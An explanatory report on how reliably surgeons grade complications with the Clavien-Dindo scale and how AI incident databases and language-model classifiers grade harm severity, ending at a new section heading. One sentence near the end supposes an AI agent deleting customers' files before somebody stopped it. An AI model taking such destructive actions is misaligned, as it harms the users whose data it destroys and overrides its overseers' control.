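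Erkkilä, Veitonmäki and colleagues cite two more surveys with similar results in *Does every Clavien-Dindo complication matter?*. In one, 74 urologists graded 70 short summaries of complications after keyhole surgery for kidney stones, with a kappa of 0.46. In the other, 81 committee members of the European Association of Urology graded 35 scenarios, with a kappa of 0.40. Most of the committee members had academic posts and knew the scale, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for their disagreement.

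Agreement was higher in a test at McGill University in Montreal. Sixteen attending urologists and 16 trainees graded 20 complications taken from a year of the department's quality meetings. They had three minutes for each case and could not discuss it. Pairs of raters agreed 75% of the time, and kappa was 0.71. On three cases, all 32 raters chose the same grade.

The hardest case at McGill was a patient with a suspected bladder perforation, whom doctors kept on a ventilator in intensive care for observation. Sixteen raters chose grade II, seven chose IVa, and the other nine chose I, IIIa or IIIb. Pairs of raters agreed only 30% of the time (kappa 0.19). The definitions support more than one grade because the patient was in intensive care, which suggests grade IV, but received little treatment for the complication itself.

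McGill's raters may have done better because they all worked in one department and were grading its own cases, some of which they may have heard discussed at the meetings. The Polish raters came from nine centres. Training is a less likely reason, since both groups had just been introduced to the scale. McGill's organisers went through it with examples and answered questions, and the Polish respondents saw a presentation of it.

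Seniority made no clear difference to agreement in Poland or at McGill, as in 2004. McGill's trainees agreed slightly better than its attendings (kappa 0.79 against 0.64), perhaps because trainees prepare the reports for the quality meetings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Deciding whether there is a complication to grade

Some of the low figures come mostly from disagreement about whether the scale applies, rather than which grade to give. By design, the European survey included complications that happened during the operation. Clavien-Dindo covers only complications that happen afterwards, so the right answer was that the scale did not apply. Between 27.5% and 67.2% of respondents gave that answer, depending on the scenario, and kappa for this judgement was only 0.15. The survey's overall kappa of 0.40 therefore combines agreement on two tasks, recognising a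 complication that the scale covers and grading it.

Veterinary surgeons have tried to separate these tasks. In *Comparison of two postoperative complication grading systems*, Barrett, Bleedorn and colleagues (2022) asked four specialists to grade 76 problems after knee and shoulder operations on dogs, using an adapted version of Clavien-Dindo. Instead of grading a problem, the specialists could call it a sequela or a failure to cure, both of which the scale excludes. The intraclass correlation was 0.62, but it rose to 0.975 when the researchers left out the nine cases in which at least one specialist had given one of these answers.

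The higher figure somewhat overstates the scale's reliability, because the researchers removed the cases in which a rater had raised the question. In most of the nine, other raters had given the same problem a grade of 1 or 2. But such a large change from removing nine cases suggests that the specialists found it much harder to decide whether to give a grade than to choose between grades. Agreement on an older veterinary scale was about 0.85 with or without the nine cases. That scale has only three main categories and does not require raters to separate out these outcomes. Barrett and colleagues also note that an earlier study of hip surgery found very good agreement, but its cases had been screened in advance so that only true complications remained.

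Head and neck surgeons had a related problem with patients who had several complications. In *Modified Clavien-Dindo Classification for Adverse Events in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery*, researchers divided 43 specialists into four groups, gave each group its own vignettes (35 in total), and converted each answer into a score on the Comprehensive Complication Index. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.74 but varied widely between groups, from 0.58 to 0.86.

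Raters agreed most on vignettes that described one complication and stated its treatment explicitly, such as one where staff rush a patient to the operating room. On vignettes with several complications, some raters recorded the same wound infection twice, as a surgical complication and as a medical one, which raised the patient's score. Raters also disagreed about whether nerve damage counts as organ failure. Some of the disagreement came from the survey software, which made it hard to see the instructions and the whole vignette while grading. Raters might agree more if they used the modified scale on paper instead of in the software.

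### The grades that cause most trouble

All of these tests used written cases, whereas Erkkilä and colleagues studied grades that urologists had assigned from patients' charts after 1,286 kidney tumour operations in 12 Finnish hospitals. In a central review, two of the researchers then went through the local grades together and corrected those they thought wrong.

| Grade assigned by the hospital | Complications | Corrected by the reviewers |
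|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | 71 (54%) |
| 2 | 263 | 41 (16%) |
| 3 to 5 | 123 | 13 (11%) |

Most grade 1 entries were for urinary retention, wound problems or a prolonged hospital stay, and the reviewers did not count a long stay by itself as a complication. Erkkilä and colleagues write that many entries were "just 'something less than CD2'", meaning less than grade 2. Grade 2 usually requires a specific drug or a transfusion, which a reviewer can look up.

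The correction rates may understate how often independent raters would disagree, because the reviewers apparently knew the local grade before they decided, and leaving a grade alone is easier than changing it. The study also merged the subgrades, which removed one source of disagreement. However, the reviewers' decisions were not necessarily right, and the study did not test whether a second pair of reviewers would have made the same corrections.

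The review narrowed the gap between hospitals' complication rates, but most of it remained. Across Finland's five university hospital regions, the number of complications per 100 operations ranged from 32 to 62 before the review and from 30 to 54 afterwards. Erkkilä and colleagues suspect that one region had a high rate of grade 2 complications partly because its staff had more training with the scale and so recorded more of them. Correcting grades does not help much if some hospitals record events that others overlook. The researchers would leave grade 1 out of comparisons.

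Agreement in the kidney stone survey was also lowest for the mildest cases, with a kappa of 0.30 for cases without a complication and 0.36 for grade I. It was highest for deaths.

Liver surgeons had more trouble near the top of the scale. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* (Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues, 2026), two experienced surgeons independently graded 65 discharge letters, chosen so that most grades were about equally common. Their kappa was 0.75, which implies they gave the same grade to roughly 51 letters.

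| Grade | Letters | Kappa between the two surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| No complication | 11 | 1.00 |
| I | 8 | 0.87 |
| II | 8 | 0.68 |
| IIIa | 8 | 0.72 |
| IIIb | 8 | 0.66 |
| IVa | 8 | 0.41 |
| IVb | 6 | 0.48 |
| V | 8 | 0.93 |

These values are rough because most grades had only six to eight letters. Even so, the good agreement on grade I needs explaining, given the results from urology. One possible explanation is that a doctor had already decided what was worth mentioning in each letter and left out many doubtful events. The Finnish urologists had to make that decision themselves from the charts.

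The poor agreement on grades IVa and IVb fits the case of the ventilated patient at McGill. A rater has to judge whether the patient's life was in danger and then count the failing organs. Both are harder to look up than whether the patient had a second operation.

Subgrades also reduce agreement somewhat. When the McGill researchers merged IIIa with IIIb and IVa with IVb, kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.76. The kidney stone survey also found better agreement on grades III and IV than on their subgrades. The seemingly objective line between IIIa and IIIb depends on whether the patient had a general anaesthetic, but hospitals differ in which procedures they do under general anaesthesia. If a written case does not mention the anaesthetic, raters probably assume whatever is normal where they work.

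One remedy is to settle such cases in advance. *Determining the effectiveness of fibrin sealants in reducing complications*, the protocol for a neck surgery trial, lists common complications with their grades. The trial's team wrote the list because raters in an earlier study had disagreed about procedures done outside the operating theatre.

### Habits within one hospital

Pancreatic surgeons have a separate scale, with grades A, B and C, for complications such as bleeding, leaks of pancreatic fluid and slow emptying of the stomach. Hendriks and colleagues had 52 raters in eight countries use this scale to grade patients from their own hospitals. The raters also all graded the same six vignettes, with the printed definitions in front of them.

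On the vignettes, the raters agreed 68% of the time when they only had to separate grades B and C from anything milder. When B and C counted as different answers, agreement fell to 55%. These are poor results, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of the two-way choices. On patients from their own hospital, raters agreed on the two-way choice 84% of the time, with rates at individual hospitals ranging from 72% to 93%.

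Hendriks and colleagues suggest that raters who work together learn to grade in the same way, which would explain why they agree better with each other. This is plausible, but the vignettes were also harder than the hospitals' own cases. The researchers had built the vignettes from complex patients and altered some details to raise particular problems, whereas many of the hospitals' own patients had no serious complication. A fairer test would use only the vignettes and compare agreement between raters from the same hospital with agreement between raters from different hospitals. The study collected the answers needed for this but reports only the overall figure.

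Inexperience doesn't explain the disagreement well, because the typical rater had used these definitions for five years. Explaining the definitions further doesn't seem to be enough either. In 2022 a Dutch group noticed that complication rates varied widely between 16 hospitals and blamed inadequate training. The group held online meetings for the people who entered the data, but they still disagreed about example cases even with the exact definitions on screen.

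Many of the raters in the international study blamed the definitions. A pancreatic leak moves from grade A to grade B when it causes a "clinically relevant change of management", but the scale does not define which changes count. One surgeon chose grade C for a case that all his colleagues graded B, explaining that the whole course of events "felt more like a type C complication". He was grading his overall impression of the case, and raters have little reason to avoid doing this when a definition depends on an undefined phrase.

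### Language models as raters

Warmer and colleagues also gave their discharge letters to six language models, with definitions of the grades but no examples of graded letters. Four of the models were open-weight, so a hospital can run them on its own computers. On all 650 letters, these four matched the first surgeon's grade 75% to 78% of the time. About half the letters described no complication, and most models did well on those.

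The 65 letters that both surgeons graded are a harder test, because the severe grades are more common in them:

| Rater | Kappa with the first surgeon |
|---|---|
| Second surgeon | 0.75 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.54 |

The two proprietary models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, graded a different set of 50 letters, in which each grade was about equally common. Each model was correct on 78%, compared with 60% to 70% for the open-weight models on the same letters. When the models only had to separate grades up to IIIa from more severe ones, GPT-5.1 was correct on 98% and Gemini 3 Pro on 94%. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better. A grade counted as correct if it matched a single surgeon's, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been the surgeon's.

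The large errors are more informative than the averages. In 41 letters, at least one open-weight model's grade was three or more grades away from the surgeon's. In ten of these, the patient had spent a long time in intensive care for monitoring without further treatment, and models had assigned grade IV, much as some of McGill's urologists had done with their ventilated patient. In another seven, it was unclear whether a procedure after the operation was a response to a complication or part of the planned cancer treatment. Some of the same gaps in the definitions seem to cause trouble for both people and models. Taking the most common answer of the four open-weight models reduced these large errors from 41 to 14, but raised overall accuracy only to 79%.

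In *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Perrone, Danilovic and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots did better than doctors at grading shorter texts. The free versions of six chatbots and 21 urologists and residents at a hospital in São Paulo graded 137 brief descriptions of complications after kidney stone surgery. The chatbots matched the reference grade on 79% to 84% of the descriptions, while the median physician matched it on 71%.

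This is an easier task than grading a discharge letter, which may run to several pages and describe several complications. The descriptions also came from the published kidney stone survey, so the chatbots' training data may have included them and half of the reference grades. The other reference grades were the most common answers of the senior urologists in the study, which should, if anything, have helped the physicians.

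The chatbots also agreed with each other more closely than the physicians did. This is limited evidence that their grades were accurate, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. When the researchers repeated the test, each chatbot gave between 88% and 96% of the descriptions the same grade as before.

The six chatbots mentioned that a case could have more than one grade in at most 2.4% of their classifications, and three of them never did. Copilot did so for the drainage of an abscess near the kidney, which it graded IIIa if the surgeon used a needle through the skin and IIIb if the surgeon used open surgery. This was useful because the description did not include the fact that decides the grade.

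The São Paulo study also included a small test of whether guidance improves agreement. The physicians graded 69 case summaries, read a list of complications with their agreed grades, and then graded the same summaries again. The median share of matching grades rose from 70% to 77%, but the measure the researchers had chosen in advance showed no evidence of improvement. The list may not have covered the points the physicians disagreed on, or they may not have consulted it much.

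### How some tests get figures above 0.9

The choice of statistic can make the same ratings look mediocre or excellent. Perrone and colleagues report agreement between their physicians of 0.93 on Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses, but 0.62 on AC1, which does not. They argue that an unweighted measure makes no sense for ordered grades, which is a fair point when summarising many cases. But when a decision depends on one boundary, such as whether a complication counts as grade III or higher, a near miss across that boundary is still an error.

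Earlier papers often leave out which statistic they used. Perrone and colleagues list figures of 0.92 for surgery on obese patients and 0.64 to 0.88 for head and neck surgery, but could not identify the statistic behind them. Another high figure, 0.91 from children's surgery, is a Kendall's W. Like a correlation, it measures only whether raters put the cases in the same order.

Cases in which nothing went wrong can also raise the result. In February 2026, 60 surgeons and infection specialists tested a new scale for surgical wounds, described in *Dehiscence, infection, seroma, haematoma (DISH)*. The average AC2 was 0.96 and average accuracy was 93%. When the researchers left out ratings of zero, which mean the wound did not have that problem, accuracy fell on every part of the scale. It was 78% for the treatment of wounds that had reopened, 77% for the signs of infection and 75% for those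 of seroma, a build-up of fluid. The raters were very good at recognising healthy wounds but less good at the harder task of grading unhealthy ones.

### A fair range for the whole scale

The table leaves out the wound scale and the veterinary test. Its last column gives each study's own measure, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Setting | Raters | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General surgery, 2004 | 144 | 14 written cases | 90% correct |
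| General surgery, 2009 | 7 centres | 11 difficult cases | 89% agreement |
| Kidney stones, 2012 | 74 | 70 summaries | Kappa 0.46 |
| Urology, McGill, 2013 | 32 | 20 cases from one department | Kappa 0.71 |
| Urology, Poland, 2014 | 171 | 9 cases | Kappa 0.45 |
| Children's urology, 2016 | 51, of whom 40 finished | Written cases | Alpha 0.49, or 0.63 without the suffix |
| Urology, Europe, 2017 | 81 | 35 scenarios, some outside the scale | Kappa 0.40 |
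| Kidney tumours, Finland, 2021 | Hospital staff, then 2 reviewers | 517 complications from charts | 24% of grades corrected |
| Pancreatic scale, 2024 | 52 | 6 vignettes | 68% with two levels, 55% with three |
| Head and neck, modified scale, 2025 | 43 | 35 vignettes | Alpha 0.74 on the combined score |
| Liver surgery, 2026 | 2 | 65 discharge letters | Kappa 0.75 |
| Kidney stones, São Paulo, 2026 | 21 | 137 short descriptions | AC1 0.62, AC2 0.93 |

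A fair range for kappa and similar measures across the full set of Clavien-Dindo grades is about 0.4 to 0.75, with no credit for near misses. Two surgeons who grade the same case separately will probably choose the same grade between half and four fifths of the time. Agreement is often near the bottom of the range when raters come from many hospitals and some cases are borderline. It is usually higher when complications are simply split into minor and major, and the two liver surgeons reached a kappa of 0.84 this way. But even two levels can produce a lot of disagreement when the line between them is vague, as it was in the pancreatic vignettes.

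## What AI incident databases record about severity, and how reliable it is

Surgeons have tested their severity scale at least a dozen times, but there is much less evidence on how reliable severity grades for AI incidents are. The OECD published an accuracy score for a classifier it has since replaced. The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades incidents with a language model, and its team has reported an informal spot-check and a pilot study of ten incidents. Two of the main incident collections do not grade severity.

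### Where the records come from and who grades them

An AIID entry has a title, a description, a date and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AIID nor the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a field for severity. AIAAIC sorts harms by type, such as environmental or financial, but only its premium members can see this data. In September 2024, the AIID held 759 incidents, and AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues.

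AIAAIC also has a wider scope than the AIID. One entry covers smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Agarwal and Nene would exclude it because no AI application caused the smog. Grading the whole repository would therefore mix harm from AI systems with harm from data centres.

Agarwal and Nene propose adding a severity field, with four grades for incidents in critical digital infrastructure. In their examples, the grade depends heavily on reach. A nationwide outage is "critical" and a regional one "moderate", so a regional outage that cut off emergency calls could rank below a national one that mostly interrupted film streaming.

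The OECD's monitor uses software alone to grade severity. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o then pick out the events that fit the OECD's definitions of an incident or hazard. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and fills in the remaining fields, including harm type and severity. By early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. Its description of the current method does not define the severity levels or report how often o3-mini assigns them correctly.

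The monitor's method until November 2024 is better documented. OECD's *Event Registry data* lists four levels: death, serious but non-fatal physical injury, other harm, and hazard. These are fairly easy to check, since news stories usually mention any deaths. But the third level covers psychological, financial and reputational harm along with very minor injuries, so losing a home because of a faulty fraud algorithm would get the same grade as a bruise.

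A small language model assigned these levels after reading only three sentences, the one describing the incident and the two after it. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 76%. Each incident had exactly one correct level and the OECD averaged over all cases, so the model chose the wrong level about a quarter of the time. That is a high error rate for a scale with such simple criteria, though the three sentences may often have left out the outcome.

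The AIID's severity grades come from outside projects. Researchers at CSET graded 100 incidents by hand, and the MIT tracker now covers the whole database.

| Collection | Source of the records | Who grades severity | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, its own fields | Public reports, mostly news | Nobody | None |
| AIID, first CSET taxonomy | 100 AIID incidents | CSET's annotators | Five grades, plus "unclear" |
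| AIID, second CSET taxonomy | 214 AIID incidents by early 2025 | Nobody | No overall grade |
| AIAAIC | Public reports | Nobody | None |
| OECD monitor, until November 2024 | News articles | A small language model | Four levels |
| OECD monitor, since then | News articles | o3-mini | Levels without published definitions |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | All AIID incidents | A language model | Five grades in each of 13 harm categories |

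### The first CSET scale

CSET created its first taxonomy for the AIID in 2021. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the definition of each grade and the number of incidents in it:

| Grade | Harm to people | Other harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Not mentioned | "Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied" | 46 |
| Minor | Not mentioned | "Limited damage" to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | 19 |
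| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | Financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties "materially affected" | 12 |
| Severe | A "small number" of people gravely injured or killed | The same interests "significantly disrupted" at a regional or national scale | 6 |
| Critical | "Many" people killed | Interests "seriously disrupted" at a national or global scale | None listed |
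| Unclear | | | 16 |

The upper grades combine harms that have no common measure. An incident can be graded moderate because somebody broke a wrist, a company lost money or the police arrested the wrong person. CSET presumably judged these about equally bad, but the definitions give a rater no way to check that judgement or extend it to a new case.

The wording also leaves many boundaries between levels unclear. A wrongful arrest could count as "limited damage" to civil liberties (minor) or as liberties "materially affected" (moderate). National disruption appears under both severe and critical, so the grade depends on whether the rater thinks a country was "significantly" or "seriously" disrupted. The scale gives no figures for a "small number" of deaths or for "many". Injuries first appear at moderate, so a scratched arm could be rated above limited damage to a country's political system.

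The definition of every severity level from minor upwards also includes harm that nearly occurred, so a car that kills a pedestrian and a car that just misses one are both severe. CSET recorded near misses in a separate field, so in principle a reader can separate the two cases. But the annotators marked 41 incidents as harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44. They left severity unclear in only 16 incidents, so at least 27 incidents have a severity grade even though the annotators had not established whether any harm occurred.

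CSET's severity grades are also inconsistent with its count of fatal incidents. CSET recorded deaths in eight incidents, and by its definitions every fatal incident should be severe or critical. But only six incidents are graded severe, and at most one can be critical, because the listed grades account for 99 of the 100 incidents. At least one fatal incident must therefore be graded too low or "unclear". This is a small error, but whether somebody died is about the easiest fact to check in a news report, so annotators probably made more mistakes on grades that depend on words such as "materially".

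### Why the second taxonomy has no overall grade

CSET's next taxonomy dropped the overall severity grade. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) developed the framework behind it, described in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, during a year of annotating about 100 incidents. They leave severity and spread to future work, and say that research into suitable measures is continuing, especially for intangible harms.

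The framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or misinformation, because people tend to agree on whether tangible harm occurred, while "reasonable people often disagree" about intangible harm. This disagreement probably also made severity hard to grade, since annotators using the first scale had to rank both kinds of harm together.

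For tangible harm, the second taxonomy also solves the old problem with near misses. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise a red light. Annotators record a harm event if the car injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps out of the way, and an issue if nobody is near the junction. For intangible harm, the taxonomy does not separate events from issues, because news reports often have too little detail to tell them apart.

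Annotators also record some facts that a severity scale could use, such as how many people were injured. These may be the second taxonomy's most useful contribution to rating severity, because anyone who later writes a scale can apply it to the recorded numbers without rereading the reports. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently before others review the result. CSET therefore has the data to measure how often the annotators agree, but the charts don't include that figure.

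### Grades from a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades far more incidents than CSET's annotators did. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, puts the number at 1,600. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains how he built the tool. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms in each category. It then graded the severity of those harms in a separate step.

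The second step used only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. This should make the grade less sensitive to how alarming an article sounds. But if the model omits a harm when it summarises the reports, no later step will recover it.

The scale originally had ten categories: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, so its *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13. Each category has five grades: negligible, minor, substantial, severe, and catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

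MIT FutureTech published definitions for the ten original categories, based on the work of CSET and Mylius. It wrote them for a survey in which experts estimated future harm, so the tracker's own wording may differ in places. Four of the categories look like this:

| Grade | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or limited restrictions | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
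| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or more | Data of more than 1 million people |
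| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

Numbers make this scale easier to apply than CSET's, at least for money and privacy. Two people who know that a company lost $3 million will both choose grade 3. But a loss of $50 billion has no grade, because severe ends at $10 billion and catastrophic starts at $100 billion. And if "casualties" includes the injured, as it often does, a crash that seriously injures ten people and kills nobody fits both grade 2 and grade 3.

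The categories without numbers are harder to apply. In the rights column, grades 2 and 3 both cover incidents that affect thousands of people, and a rater has to separate "severe" restrictions from "major" violations. The definitions give no clear grade for a fairly typical AI incident, in which someone spends a month in jail because of a false facial recognition match. The restriction is severe, but it affects only one person. For differential treatment, MIT FutureTech uses the word "systemic" in grades 2, 4 and 5. Under democratic norms, election interference is grade 2, so a rater has to call it "minor".

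The scale also covers a very wide range. The catastrophic grade for physical harm requires more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence, which leaves four grades for everything else. One death gets the same grade as 99, and 100 deaths get the same grade as several hundred thousand. The scale therefore does little to separate the incidents already in the database, though it may suit a survey about the future of AI. It also measures financial losses in total dollars, so a pensioner's loss of $9,000 in savings to a voice-cloning scam is classed as negligible.

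Mylius does not claim that a grade means the same thing in every category, which is sensible because grade 3 in the definitions above covers both a death and a $2 million loss. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's dashboard charts incidents by their highest rating in any category and lets users filter by that rating, and both features treat the grades as comparable. One bar in the chart can contain fatal crashes, expensive software errors and leaks of customer data, so its height has no clear meaning.

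The earliest evidence on the tracker's accuracy comes from spot-checks. In April 2025 Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the rating of a human who read the same reports. For physical harm, two points separate grade 1, which includes incidents with no injuries, from grade 3, which includes deaths. Some incidents had much wider gaps, which Mylius could sometimes trace to sparse or inconsistent reports. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers, which is consistent with the problems in the definitions. Mylius called the 20% figure preliminary, and it is not a measured error rate.

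### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal test. The team chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and classified each incident independently. They followed the same instructions as the language models and could not use outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for every rating.

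The reviewers rated severity in ten harm categories, which gave 100 ratings. They also assigned each incident a risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. This level is a legal classification of how people use a system, and it differs from severity because a system with a low level can still cause serious harm. The remaining classifications covered each incident's cause, risk domain and subdomain.

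Before their discussion, the two reviewers had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU risk level, which the team describes as "fair" and "moderate". The team says the disagreement likely came from incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and the amount of judgement involved.

Eight language models then classified the same incidents, and the team compared their answers with the reviewers' consensus. Four were from Anthropic (Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time), two were from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and the other two were Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2. On harm severity, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' 0.31 with the original instructions, with Haiku, Gemma and Kimi doing so by the widest margins. On EU risk level, four of the eight did worse than chance (a negative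 kappa).

The team then tried to improve the instructions for EU risk level by having Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially for answers that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications. The team tested each clarification alone and all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five classifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that classification by language models is about as accurate as the human baseline and a viable way to scale up the tracker.

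### What the pilot can support

The low agreement between the reviewers is probably the pilot's most important result for severity, but it is hard to interpret. The 100 severity ratings are not independent because they come from only ten incidents, and a reviewer who misunderstands one report can change several of that incident's ten ratings. The team warns that the classifications with ten ratings are very uncertain, and the same warning should apply to severity despite its 100 ratings.

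An uneven mix of grades can also produce a low kappa even when raters usually agree, as in the earlier example of the kappa paradox. Most of the 100 ratings were probably "negligible", since an incident usually causes harm in only a few of the ten categories and "negligible" also covers no harm. *Harm Severity*, an earlier version of the tracker from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, had only one incident in its dataset with environmental damage above negligible.

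Suppose each reviewer rated 90 of the 100 as negligible and 10 as minor, and they agreed on 84 of the negligible ratings and 4 of the minor ones. They would have agreed on 88% of the ratings, but kappa would be only 0.33. If each reviewer had instead split the ratings evenly between the two grades, a kappa of about 0.3 would mean they agreed on only 65%.

Most of the 88% agreement in this example came from categories in which nothing had happened. At least one reviewer saw some harm in 16 of the ratings, and the reviewers agreed on only four of those. These 16 are the ratings that matter for judging how bad an incident was. The quadratic weights also count large disagreements more heavily, so a few disputes between negligible and severe could account for much of a low kappa.

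The comparison between people and models favours the models. The team compared the two reviewers with each other, but compared each model with the consensus, which should contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first answers. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, they never both get the same rating wrong, and they always reach the right answer after discussion. They will agree on 60% of the ratings before discussion. A model that matches the consensus on 60% would equal this "human baseline", although it is wrong on 40% of the ratings and each reviewer is wrong on only 20%.

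Comparing each model with the reviewers' original ratings would measure people and models the same way, and the pilot has already collected the data. Until this is done, the statement on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pages that the tool's agreement with experts is "comparable" to that between two experts is accurate but easy to misread as meaning that the model grades as well as an expert.

Low agreement among reviewers also sets a baseline that is easier for models to beat. Models did well on severity, where the reviewers' kappa was 0.31, and badly on EU risk level, where it was 0.56. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the higher baseline partly explains the poor results on EU risk level. The good results on severity may likewise reflect the reviewers' low agreement more than the models' grading ability.

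The improvement on EU risk level is even weaker evidence, because Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after seeing the errors on these ten incidents, and the team tested them on the same ten. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear on new cases. The team did not revise the severity instructions this way, but it chose the best of eight models on the same small sample. For classifications with ten ratings, one changed answer moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points. The team plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check later versions, which is the right remedy.

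The team measured consistency by running each model three times on each incident. Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94% of the time on average across the five classifications. Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models, although it was one of the three best on severity. These results suggest that another run could change the severity ranking.

The pilot also did not test the current scale's categories for psychological harm, epistemic harm or child sexual exploitation and abuse, because it used only ten harm categories. Raters seem likely to disagree about psychological harm in particular, because it is hard to observe and a news report may contain little more than one person's account. The team selected incidents by risk domain rather than by severity, so the ten incidents may include hardly any severe harm, where mistakes matter most.

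### How reliance on the press distorts severity

All of these collections depend heavily on information that is already public, so a better model or a clearer scale would not solve every problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that current databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive records, such as an AI agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). The paper focuses on using such records to find the causes of incidents, but activity logs could also help in judging severity, for example by showing how many customers' files an agent deleted before somebody stopped it.

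Missing information tends to lower the grade. In the MIT tracker, a harm that no report mentions is graded negligible, so a reader cannot tell an incident that harmed nobody from one that reporters covered badly. Mylius's tool also produced a confidence rating for each incident, based on whether the reports contained enough information. This rating is worth checking alongside the severity grades, although it covers the incident as a whole and not each harm. CSET's annotators could mark severity as unclear, and did so for 16 of 100 incidents.

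Several of the tracker's grades depend on the number of people harmed, which Paeth and colleagues list among the facts that an editor may never be able to establish. When a news report says that a breach affected "many users", the model has to choose between a grade with a limit of 1,000 people and one with a limit of a million, and a careful human would also have to guess.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of an algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that many children ended up in foster care, and say that even in this case it is hard to determine when the harm ended. Other harms are so diffuse that they have no obvious individual victim. In one AIID entry, YouTube allegedly recommended more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. A rater could judge the effect negligible for each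 viewer but substantial for the country. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the tracker, which grades single incidents, misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

Early grades can also go out of date. The OECD's monitor assigns severity when it creates an entry, and adds new articles for only four days after an event. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. If a pedestrian dies in hospital two weeks after a crash, the original entry may still record an injury, while a second entry records the death. The crash is then counted twice, and one of its two grades is wrong. An entry can also overstate the harm AI caused, if an investigation later finds that AI played no part in a death.

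The MIT tracker can correct its grades more easily, because its team can run the whole database through a new model and plans to do so after the pilot. The new grades would reflect any reports that editors have added in the meantime. But a grade may then change because of new facts, different instructions or the switch to a different model, and a researcher comparing two versions of the data would need to know which.

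News value affects which incidents get a severity grade. Hoffmann and Frase found in 2023 that more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English, and they expected the database to overrepresent newsworthy harms. Less visible harms, such as a loan denied because of a wrong risk score, are less likely to appear, and the victim may not know that an algorithm was involved.

In a round-up of new incidents from early 2026, the AI Incident Database's editors explain that deepfake scams are prominent in its records because they are prominent in the news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Because financial losses are graded by amount, a wave of stories about small scams would lower the database's average severity even if AI caused as much serious harm as before.

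Changes in which incidents get reported can also make severity appear to rise. In the earlier version of the tracker, the share of incidents with only negligible toxic content fell every year for seven years, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes as an increase in severity. AI systems may well have produced worse content over that period, but the same trend would appear if journalists had grown used to mildly offensive chatbots and stopped writing about them.

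## Decide what counts as one case

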